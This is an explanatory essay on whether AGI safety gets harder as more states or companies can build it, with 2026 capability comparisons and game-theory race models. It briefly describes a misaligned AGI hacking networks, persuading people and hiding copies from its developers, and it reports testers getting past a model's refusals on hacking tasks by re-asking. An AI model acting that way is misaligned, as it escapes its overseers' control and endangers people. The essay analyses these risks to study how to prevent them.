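# How the number and identity of states able to build AGI affects the prospects for safety

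## Who could build AGI, and what counts as one decision-maker?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Most of these definitions require at least human-level performance on important work, across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy.

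Nobody has built AGI yet. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met the group's standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results. Some forecasters think AGI is close. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

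The number of states building AGI matters largely because each builder's risk also falls on the others and on states that build nothing. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing out its aims, so the model can end up pursuing something they did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. In a chatbot it is mostly a nuisance. A misaligned AGI could do nearly anything that skilled people do at a computer, and could run as many copies of itself as it could find machines for. It could break into networks, steal money, persuade people to help it, and keep spare copies where its developers could not delete them. It could do all of this across borders, so a state that had declined to build AGI would be about as exposed as the state that had built it badly.

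If so, AGI safety is a weakest-link problem, where everyone is only as safe as the least careful builder makes them. The most doubtful part of this claim is its assumption about how much harm one bad system would do before people, or other AI systems, stopped it. Someone who expects the careful builders' AI to contain the careless builder's will worry less about how many builders there are.

War and the concentration of power are separate dangers. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could neutralise a deterrent, because nobody could test a disarming strike in the real world and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach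 of individuals and small groups. Power could become concentrated even if AGI works exactly as intended, because whoever controls it may be able to dominate everyone who lacks it. Changing the number of builders can reduce one danger while increasing another. A lone builder has time for caution because it isn't racing anyone, but nobody can restrain how it uses AGI afterwards.

### States, companies and decision processes

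An actor here is a state, company or coalition able to build AGI. Debates about the AGI race mostly count states, which makes sense up to a point, since a state can regulate, take over or bomb a laboratory. But companies build the models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide when to train and release a stronger one, within the limits set by law. A decision process is the procedure an actor uses to decide whether to build, pause or deploy. One state may contain several decision processes, and companies in the same state can race each other.

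The same goes for China. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warn that American accounts often depict the country as one closed entity with a single AI drive, when many agencies and interests are involved. They add that anyone designing realistic incentives for coordination has to understand those details.

A configuration is the number and identity of the actors able to build AGI at a given time. The configurations worth comparing are a single leader, a pair of allies such as the US and the UK, a pair of rivals such as the US and China, three states, and many states. The definition includes identity because hardly anyone expects a pair of allies to behave like a pair of rivals, even though the number of states is the same.

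### The frontier in late 2026

Three American companies make the strongest public models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, passing the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

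China's contenders are companies as well. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi also have models near the top. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October Kimi overtook the models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the American company Meta on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 55 on that index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 above Kimi, at 58.

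The Chinese companies lack computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

The UK is harder to place. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both the UK and the US. The British state itself has tested models built by others. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier systems since 2023. In July 2026 it tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. They published their findings in *UK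 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

On its own, the UK is for now closer to a middle power, meaning a state that cannot build frontier AI alone but has some influence over those that can. The US and the UK could both be able to build AGI in the future if Britain either trains its own frontier models or gains a real say over what DeepMind does in London. France is in a weaker position. Its leading developer, Mistral, released a model in May 2025 that scored 135 in Epoch AI's data, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 147.

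### How far behind is China?

The front-runner's lead is how many months or years it is ahead of the next actor. According to Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the US. Chinese models have trailed by between four and fourteen months, with an average of seven. Estimates made during 2026 range from about three months to about eight, mostly because people chose different things to compare.

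The shortest is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights are free to download. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are all anyone needs to run the model. Raschka took the best open-weight model and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

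This compares open models with closed ones. It serves as a comparison of China with the US only because the best open model happens to be Chinese and the best closed ones American. As Raschka points out, it also leaves out models the laboratories have built but not released. Any single figure also depends a good deal on the date of measurement, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and, by the same arithmetic, about 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

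*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) estimates the gap in hacking skill alone. GLM-5.3 led the open models with 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and single tests can mislead. In August, for example, GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models on a benchmark for finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

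The longest of the 2026 estimates for a Chinese model comes from the US government. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams. It treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumed that the student answers correctly with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model facing a task exactly at its own level succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities of 35 models to their results on 16 benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking, and then looked for the American model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was GPT-5, about eight months older.

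DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, while NIST explains that CAISI fixed its list before seeing results and included questions that are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern across open models, which were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions can leak into the training data. Private tests are probably the better guide to who might build AGI first, since AGI has to handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

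Strictly, only the United States is at the frontier, but China also counts if we allow a lag of less than a year. Counting companies instead of states gives half a dozen or more. If American developers stopped at today's level and Chinese developers continued, the published gaps suggest that the Chinese developers would catch up in well under a year, or somewhat later if part of their speed comes from following the American lead.

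### How capability spreads

The number of capable actors tends to grow, most plainly when developers publish model weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are online, nobody can withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop others from removing its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer can hold a model back for a while, as Z.ai did in August. Axios reported that it gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By the end of October the model was widely available, and Epoch's researchers had used it to build working attacks on six recent versions of the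 Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues estimated that each attack cost about $1,000.

Running a capable model also gets cheaper. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI paid about $85 per run for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. It estimated that the same volume of text would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

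Theft would be faster than either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen), which at two bytes each take up 6 terabytes and fit on a few ordinary disks. The weights of a secret American model would likewise be expensive to produce but easy to carry. A thief who copied them would have the leader's system at once, but not the staff or the methods to train the next one.

Distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between theft and honest imitation. American agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of catching up this way. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, answers that Moonshot credits its gains to new architecture, and that its Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after the American companies had tightened their defences. This is decent evidence that distillation does not explain all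 of the progress, but it does not show how much distillation contributed.

All these routes spread the ability to run a model more readily than the ability to build the next one, which still takes chips in quantities that few can buy. The number of actors who could be first to AGI may therefore stay small for years, but the number who could have it a year after the first may be larger.

### Two games

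Restraint means slowing or forgoing, for the sake of safety, development that an actor could carry out. Defection means breaking a shared policy of restraint. Whether two states can keep such a policy depends on what each would gain by breaking it. The tables below show two simple game-theory models of this, in which states A and B each choose to restrain themselves or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. For now, the numbers only rank each state's outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

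The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each would still do better by breaking the promise. Both will hold back only if something outside the table, such as a penalty for cheating, changes the payoffs.

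The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, swaps the two highest payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best reply to restraint is restraint, and A races only if it fears that B will. Mutual restraint (worth 4 to each state) and mutual racing (worth 2 to each) are both stable. Which one they reach depends on how confident each state is that the other will hold back.

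Treating the numbers as amounts shows how confident A must be that B will hold back before restraint is the better choice. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one half. If being the only one to hold back is worth −5 instead of 1, because the rival would then dominate the world, the same calculation gives a threshold of seven eighths. A state can therefore sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because it is only 80% sure of the other side. Verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it, can raise that confidence. Good verification may be enough by itself in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to come with consequences for breaking the agreement.

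Whether the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how dangerous they think AGI is. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the 4 can represent the value of winning alone with an AGI that stays under control. If losing control is worth 0 and has probability q, racing against a restrained rival is worth 4(1 − q), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when q exceeds a quarter. Facing the same rival, a government that thinks the risk is 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it above 25% is in a trust dilemma, as long as joining a race already under way would add little to the danger.

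The value of q that matters is the one leaders believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes the general point that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Two governments looking at the same technology may be playing different games because they believe different things about it.

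## Why might each additional decision-maker make restraint harder?

In a 2021 write-up of his views on AI risk, the AI researcher Richard Ngo ranked measures that governments might take by difficulty. He rated something the US and China could settle between themselves as harder than measures that other developed countries would also have to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about misaligned AI, found this ranking very strange. He replied that political coordination gets harder the more countries it involves, the more complete their participation has to be, and the less their elites and populations want to take part.

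Yudkowsky didn't say why the number of countries should matter. Game theory and the study of international relations offer several possible reasons, which hold under different conditions. Under some assumptions, one of them implies the opposite, that additional countries make restraint easier. The number alone is also a limited guide because his other two factors matter too. For example, three governments frightened of AGI could reach agreement more easily than two that each expect to win.

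### Independent decisions

Suppose each actor has a 90% chance of holding back over some period, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is 81% with two actors (0.9 × 0.9) and 73% with three, so the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 10% with one actor to 27% with three. If the relevant decision-makers are companies, and there are six of them, the chance that all six hold back is 53%.

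Those figures cover a single period. If restraint has to last five years, and each actor has an independent 0.9 chance of holding back each year, the probability that it lasts is 0.59 with one actor, 0.35 with two and 0.21 with three.

Who the actors are can matter more than how many there are. If three actors each independently hold back with probability 0.99, the probability that all three do is 0.97, which is better than one actor at 0.9. Adding one reckless actor at 0.5 to a single actor at 0.9 lowers the probability that all hold back to 0.45, while adding five more actors at 0.9 lowers it to 0.53.

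The weakest assumption here is that the actors decide independently. Governments and companies watch each other, read the same research and react to the same accidents. A simple adjustment is to assume that half the time a shared cause, such as a frightening incident, leads all the actors to the same choice, and half the time they decide separately. If each actor has a 0.9 chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855 for two actors and about 0.81 for three. If a shared cause always determines the choice, the chance is 0.9 however many actors there are.

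Something like this may have happened in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Voicing support for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, so the episode is only weak evidence about what the companies would do. But four leaders separately coming to the same view within weeks would be a remarkable coincidence.

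Fudenberg and Koh also give a reason to expect decision-makers to match each other's choices. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when that risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk both are stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the two are likely to race together or pace together. Because the model has only two firms, it doesn't show how much harder it would be to settle on pacing with a third.

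One actor's restraint can also make another's less likely. If one company pauses, a rival may see its best chance of winning. Even if each actor still holds back 90% of the time, the chance that all do so at once could then be as low as 0.8 for two actors and 0.7 for three, which is lower than if they decided independently. It therefore matters a good deal whether a pause by one actor calms the others or tempts them to push ahead, and this probably depends on how dangerous they think AGI is.

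### The unilateralist's curse

Greed and fear of rivals are the obvious reasons an actor might fail to hold back, but having more actors can do harm even without these motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all care only about the common good. Any one of them can take a step that affects everyone. The step has an unknown true value, V. Each agent estimates V with its own random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

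If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues take V = −1 and draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 0.16. The probability that somebody takes the harmful step is 0.16 with one agent, 0.29 with two, 0.40 with three and about 0.50 with four. The agents are unbiased, and their average estimate tends to be right, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

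For AGI, the step might be switching on a system that its developers believe they have aligned. Each laboratory's tests are imperfect, so eventually one laboratory will get a reassuring result by chance, and the more laboratories there are, the sooner this will happen.

Like the earlier arithmetic, these numbers assume that the agents' errors are independent. Laboratories that use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each error is common to all the agents, the probability of a harmful step falls to 0.25 for two agents and 0.32 for three, so it still rises with the number of agents, but more slowly. However, when a shared test misleads one laboratory, it probably misleads the rest, which leaves nobody to point out the mistake.

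Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. An agent can judge its estimate as if it were the most optimistic in the group, and so demand a wider margin before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a case in which the true value is uncertain and good and bad steps are equally likely. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the curse applies mainly to agents who ignore their own fallibility, and so isn't a flaw in collective action as such. This is correct but limited, because an agent who uses the margin has to know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be cautious too. Competitors who hide their progress from each other are badly placed to do either.

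The bigger gap between the model and AGI is that Bostrom and colleagues assume the step has the same value whoever takes it. Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing believes this about AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops the assumption, with a more worrying result. If an actor thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, then the worse it believes a catastrophe would be, the sooner it is willing to go ahead. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. It can occur even if everyone judges the danger of AGI correctly, as long as each actor believes it would develop AGI more safely than its rivals, which can be true of at most one of them.

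Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar historical case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he shared the idea. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

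Laws often protect a country against the unilateralist's curse by giving one body the authority to decide, but they don't do this between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone simply obeys national law, the country that views a risky step most favourably will be the one that allows it. In their model, a majority vote would work well, and so would letting one arbitrarily chosen member of the group decide, but states competing to build AGI have not agreed to either.

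One objection to this whole argument is that people who act without permission have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and Bostrom and colleagues concede some of it. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The objection is strong where society can undo a mistake and keep the benefits of a success, but much weaker for a system that might escape its developers' control, because people may be unable to correct the mistake.

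The same arithmetic applies to a treaty that needs every signature, except that any one state can block action instead of taking it. If a pause would benefit everyone, and each of three governments has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it wouldn't, there is about a 40% chance that the pause never begins. Each additional decision-maker therefore makes it more likely both that some state builds AGI too early and that the agreement to prevent this fails.

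### The weakest link

Economists have studied a more hopeful version of the problem. Most theories of public goods add up what everyone contributes, so that each person can leave the work to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, looked at goods for which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual contributions, the community gets

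X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the rest of the wall is.

This may be less bad for AGI safety than it sounds. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a good that depends on the smallest contribution considerably less than they undersupply an ordinary public good. A landowner on the island can't rely on his neighbours' efforts, because taking a metre off the lowest wall reduces his own protection as well as theirs. He therefore has good reason to match the others. Hirshleifer uses this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

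If AGI safety is like the sea wall, states are in a trust dilemma, and each additional state is one more that the others have to trust. In the trust dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state did best to hold back if it was more than 50% sure that its rival would too. With two rivals, either of which can spoil the outcome by racing, it needs to be more than 50% sure that both will hold back. If the two decide independently, it needs to be about 71% sure of each. In the harsher case, where being the only one to hold back was worth −5, the requirement rises from 87.5% for one rival to about 94% for each of two.

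Landowners also differ in how much they care about floods. Suppose each prefers a random wall height between 0 and 1 metre, and nobody will build higher than he wants to. The best wall they can agree on is the lowest of the preferred heights. On average, this is half a metre with one landowner, a third of a metre with two and a quarter of a metre with three. Secrecy makes the outcome worse. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies weakest-link goods when each participant knows only their own cost of contributing. It finds several possible equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

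The analogy's main weakness for AGI is that nobody on the island gains by having the lowest wall, whereas a developer who skimps on safety may finish first. The race models with n teams all include a prize for finishing first, which can turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Hirshleifer's hopeful result applies to the extent that actors believe winning carelessly would harm the winner too.

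Some parts of safety follow the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer calls best-shot, where the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to align AGI and publishes it, all the others can use it, so each additional laboratory adds a chance of success. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods even more than ordinary ones, because everyone would like somebody else to provide them. Having more actors is still an advantage here, but only if the breakthrough comes before the least careful actor goes ahead, and that actor uses it.

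### Playing the game repeatedly

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating. Suppose there are n players and many rounds. In each round a player can hold back, giving up 1 unit to produce a total benefit of b = 1.5 units that all n players share equally. With two players, one who holds back gives up 1 and gets back 0.75, a net loss of 0.25, so in a single round neither would hold back. Yet if both hold back, each gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

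Now suppose all the players hold back until one of them races, after which they all race forever. While everyone holds back, each player gets b − 1 per round. A player who races first gets a share of what the other n − 1 produce in that round, (n − 1)b/n, and nothing afterwards. This one-time payoff is 0.75 with two players and 1 with three.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. A payoff of b − 1 in every round is worth (b − 1)/(1 − δ) in total, so the players will keep to the arrangement if

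(b − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b/n,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n − b)/((n − 1)b).

With b = 1.5, this gives a minimum δ of 1/3 for two players and 1/2 for three. The third player makes cooperation harder because a cheat now benefits from the contributions of two others instead of one, while the payoff from mutual cooperation stays at 0.5 a round. Each further player raises the minimum by less, and it never exceeds 2/3.

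The discount factor, δ, is lower when players are less patient or think the game may soon end. If a government sees a 40% chance each year that AGI will arrive and end the contest, its δ can't be above 0.6, which is enough for three players but too low for ten.

The result reverses if each player's restraint gives every player a fixed benefit v, however many players there are. Take v = 0.75, which makes the two-player game exactly the same as before. A third player who holds back now adds 0.75 for everyone, where previously it would have diluted everyone's share. Honest players get nv − 1 a round, a cheat gets (n − 1)v once, and the condition becomes

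δ ≥ (1 − v)/((n − 1)v).

| Players | Minimum δ if they divide a total benefit of 1.5 | Minimum δ if every player gets 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

In the fixed-benefit version, more players make cooperation easier, because each would lose more if it broke down. This version seems to fit misalignment better, because one state's safety doesn't leave less for the others. If a third state could cause a global catastrophe and refrains, everyone is safer by the full amount. The first formula alone is therefore not enough to argue from repeated games that three actors are worse than two.

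Punishing a cheat by racing forever also harms the states that do the punishing. Once somebody has cheated, everyone would do better to forgive and start again, and a potential cheat can foresee this. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) therefore asks which threats states would still want to carry out if they could renegotiate. In his version, a cheat has to make amends by holding back for a round while the others race. This threat is believable only if the others prefer carrying it out to resuming cooperation at once.

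With two players and a fixed benefit of 0.75, they do. The injured player gets 0.75 during the punishment and would get only 0.5 by resuming. With three players, each of the two injured ones still gets 0.75 from the punishment, but resuming would give them 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. They would rather forgive, so the threat is empty. When restraint costs c, and is worth the same v to those who race as to those who hold back, Barrett's condition for full cooperation comes to

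n ≤ 1 + c/v.

Here that is 2.33, so the test is met only with two players. Surprisingly, if the players divide the benefit, the test is also narrowly met with three, because there is less to gain by forgiving.

Barrett finds that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others, and that it is hardest to sustain where the world would gain most from it. If restraint on AGI is enormously valuable, the states that should punish a cheat will be strongly tempted to readmit it to the agreement. Barrett's result assumes a prisoner's dilemma, though. States that believe AGI is dangerous enough to put them in a trust dilemma don't need to threaten each other in the same way, since none of them wants to race if the others hold back.

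All of this also assumes that there will be a next round. If a single defection is enough to reach AGI first and win outright, the threat of later retaliation deters no one. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes a standard remedy of splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that no single act of cheating gains much. For AGI, this could mean agreeing on limits for a few months at a time and checking compliance before each renewal.

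### Finding and punishing the cheat

Retaliation also requires the actors to know who cheated. A group of n actors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two actors, three for three and six for four. In each pair, both sides have secrets to protect and reasons for suspicion. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares today's nuclear diplomacy with the two-sided Cold War and concludes that the number of leaderships that would have to agree seems overwhelming. It lists the leaders of nine nuclear states, which makes 36 pairs. A joint inspectorate would cut the work to nine sets of inspections if all nine states trusted the inspectors.

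Adding a third state to an agreement between two makes it harder to tell who broke it. If the US and China have agreed to a pause, the US is complying, and there is evidence that someone is training a forbidden model, the US knows that China is responsible. With a third state in the agreement, the US has two suspects, and it may accuse the wrong one or wait for better evidence while the guilty state gets further ahead. False accusations also become more common. If inspectors wrongly accuse each honest state in 5% of years, an agreement between two states has at least one false accusation in about 10% of years, and an agreement among three in about 14%.

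Delayed responses to cheating make restraint harder even with two players. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deployed them, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a bigger lead before its rival could respond. Anything that makes it take longer to identify who cheated would presumably have the same effect.

Even after a cheat is found, each additional state makes it harder to punish the cheat without hurting others. Oye argues that two-player reasoning fails here, because it assumes that retaliation harms only the defector. If the US answers Chinese cheating by resuming its own race to AGI, a third state that kept its word also faces the extra danger and may start racing in self-defence, so retaliation meant to contain defection can spread it. Oye's example is 1914, when alliances meant that retaliating against one member amounted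 to retaliating against all of them. He contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis, where two governments only had to work out what they wanted from each other.

Oye points out that a larger group of states is also more likely to include one that cares little about the future, can't tell cooperation from cheating, or is too weak at home to carry out its policy. The last problem applies to AGI because a government may sincerely promise restraint and then fail to control its companies.

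States can reduce these problems by building institutions. A written list of forbidden activities clarifies what counts as cheating, and joint enforcement lets states penalize only the offender. Oye cites CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan agreed on which technologies to keep from the Soviet Union. For AGI, cutting off a cheat's supply of chips would be a more precise penalty than resuming the race. But setting up such an institution itself requires considerable cooperation.

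The other option is to deal with fewer states. Oye notes that this works well in trade, where two countries can open their markets to each other without including anyone else. It works badly for an embargo, since a single supplier outside the agreement can sell the target what it needs. Restraint on AGI is more like an embargo. Two states can negotiate more easily without a third, but if the third can build AGI, they are still exposed to whatever it builds.

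## Do models of an AI race find two competitors safer than three?

The best-known model of an AI race and most later ones find two competitors safer than three. In the simplest case of the best-known model, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 75%. The main exception is a 2025 model in which two competitors are more dangerous than any other number. In all these models, competitors don't negotiate. Each chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others are doing the same, and the models calculate how careful they end up being. Their results for a third competitor differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the disaster.

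### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish their AIs.

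A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's safe victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

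Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ = 1, that is enough for the least capable team possible to draw level with a fully cautious team of the highest capability, but if μ = 6, it closes only a sixth of the gap between them.

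Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing its own. The answer depends on what the teams know about each other. Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays back if

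(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing its lead. Its safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or complete safety if Δ is bigger than e. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The leader always wins this race, but the team behind creates the danger because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead of it.

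A third team adds risk by narrowing the gap. If n teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the gap between the top two is one of those pieces. Its average length is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. At an enmity of 1, safety equals the gap, so the average risk of disaster is 2/3 with two teams and 3/4 with three. This agrees with the general formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for cases where μ is no larger than e:

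risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

A fourth team brings the risk to 80% and a fifth to 83%, so each newcomer adds less than the one before.

Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. If μ stays at 1 and enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 42% with two teams and 53% with three. Three moderately hostile teams are then safer than two bitter enemies, whose risk is 67%. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, in which teams promise to give away part of the prize if they win, improves safety by reducing enmity. Giving half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory has the same effect on safety as halving enmity.

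### What the teams know

If teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning in a rival's place is worth se. The price is an extra risk ε of causing a disaster, but the team pays it only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the price balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

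s = μ/(en).

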